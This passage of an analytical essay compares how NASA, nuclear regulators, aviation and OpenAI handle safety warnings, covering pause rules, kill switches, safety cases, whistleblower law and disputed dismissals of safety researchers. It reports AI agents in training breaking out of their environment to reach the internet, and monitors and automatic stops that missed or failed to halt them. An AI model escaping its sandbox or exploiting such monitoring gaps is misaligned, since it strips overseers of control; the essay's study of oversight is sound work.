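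In the Starliner case, NASA gave more weight to doubts than to a good test result, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, said the memory of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision. It is hard to credit any particular rule, though, because NASA also had an unusually good alternative. A SpaceX capsule could bring the two astronauts home, whereas Columbia's managers thought nothing could be done for their crew. The decision extended the astronauts' stay to about nine months, and two other astronauts lost their seats on the SpaceX flight. Starliner then landed safely without them, so someone judging by the outcome might call the decision a false alarm.

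NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, put the flight in the agency's most serious category of mishap. It found that engineers had not fully explained thruster failures on earlier uncrewed flights, and that the arguments over how to bring the crew home had turned hostile. NASA listened to doubts in August, but it had accepted poorly understood faults before the launch in June, and the debate was apparently unpleasant for dissenters.

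The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" against one of its safety decisions. A panel reviews the opinion, a senior manager rules on it, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal. The review and appeal took staff time, but the plant kept running throughout. No such earthquake has happened since, so it is still unknown whether Peck was right.

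A process like this also creates a dated record of each objection and reply, which researchers could use to estimate how often dissenters are right.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there, and United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. NASA's role matters because, unlike the aviation regulator, it has no power to punish pilots. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days.

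The voluntary reporting system addresses people's failure to report problems, but it can't make anyone act on the reports. Pilots reported the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, yet officials didn't act until after several accidents. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since a rise may only mean that more people are reporting it.

The number of possible reports is also very large. Madsen said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 per cent of commercial flights, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have at least 680 errors to consider daily. Nearly all would be harmless, so someone would have to pick out the few that matter.

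### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI's main new measure starts with an alert from software rather than a warning from an employee. OpenAI announced it after the Hugging Face incident, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

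OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so doubt is supposed to be enough for a pause. Before NASA lost Challenger and Columbia, it put that burden on the engineers who were worried.

That makes false alarms disruptive. Suppose, for example, that one severe alert in 50 is real and that responders can clear 80 per cent of the false ones in time. They will then pause about ten harmless runs for every dangerous one. This may be worthwhile if each pause wastes a few hours of computing, but after ten needless pauses responders will be tempted to clear the next alert too easily. Monitoring also uses computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the amount used to run the monitored models.

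The rule had a public test on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training got online and queried a chatbot. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.50 | The agent gets its first reply from outside. |
| 10.02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert. |
| 10.05 | A reviewer sees the alert. |
| About 10.32 | The 30 minutes run out. |
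| 12.34 | Staff stop the run by hand. |

The monitoring worked quickly, but staff stopped the run about two hours late. An automatic stop should have ended it but didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to OpenAI, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Some staff may have assumed that a serious alert would stop the run automatically, and so been reassured when it continued.

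OpenAI found a similar mistake when it reviewed other alerts. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it sought had counted as a sign that it had not reached the outside world, although its requests had gone out, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. This is another case of the near-miss problem, since the agents had broken out and this looked harmless only because they did not get the information.

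In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job loses access if Control Room itself fails. This should fix the kind of automatic stop that failed in September. But a faster cutoff won't help much if people still have to decide when to use it, because in September two and a half hours passed between the alert and the stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much research it interrupts unnecessarily.

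OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a good result, but OpenAI already knew the details of the attack. The monitoring's detection of the September breakout is better evidence because that incident was new, though Mediafax reports that the monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar cases.

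Restarting after a repair needs its own rule, because a repair reassures people, as a successful test does. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents during training and evaluation. They recommend that developers check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI). Such checks might have delayed OpenAI's restart in July, but they would have helped only if someone had looked for routes the repairs had missed.

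Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident for review. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These deadlines make it harder for managers to delay a report, but complicated cases can take longer, and those may well be the most serious.

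### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Six weeks later, at the launch of Control Room, OpenAI said that every research job involving agents had to have an approved safety case. Either the company moved very fast or many of these documents fall well short of the standard for safety cases in aviation.

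OpenAI's guidelines include measures that an inspector could check. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include tamper-proof records of what agents do, limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, and live monitoring that can automatically pause a run. The monitoring should catch most real problems (high recall), which usually means accepting more false alarms.

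A safety case can give staff warnings more weight if it forces managers to write down why a passed test would have detected the danger. The Nimrod's safety case did the opposite, because the people who wrote it set out to show that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer who needs approval to start a training run has the same incentive. Requiring each safety case to list staff objections, with a reply to each, would be a partial defence, because nobody could approve the case without seeing them.

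### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give employees monthly updates on their reports. They must share the reports with directors every quarter, so directors can see warnings that a manager might otherwise have softened.

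The law sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A tester who found GPT-4o "slightly off" could hardly have relied on the law. The high threshold limits mistaken complaints, but it can also exclude early warnings, which are often vague.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. The directive therefore offers less protection to someone who warns of a danger that breaks no rule. Companies normally have up to three months to tell the person what they have done about a report, but AI developers can release a model sooner than that. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra had been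 out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for raising them. It gave no details of the breach.

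The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

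The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models, and investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. They found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang said OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access. A spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny sharing confidential information outside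 the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Both sides agree that contact with an outside safety researcher was part of the dispute, but they disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was a pretext for the dismissals. The researchers' concerns had reached senior people, since Balesni had talked to a board member and a senior executive about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible. Neither account mentions a reassuring test result, so the dismissals are not an example of warnings being disregarded after a successful test.

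Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive names a private evaluator such as METR as an official recipient of reports, although outside evaluators are now among the people best placed to understand a warning about a model. Companies could fill part of this gap with written rules about what staff may tell evaluators. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and says that its employees should share information with them, except in categories such as model designs. That exception protects against leaks, but it also covers the kind of information the three researchers were worried about.

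Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. That is one dismissed employee's account of what others feel, and OpenAI says it encourages critical debate. If he is right, employees will report fewer problems, and OpenAI's managers could easily mistake the lower number for an improvement in safety.
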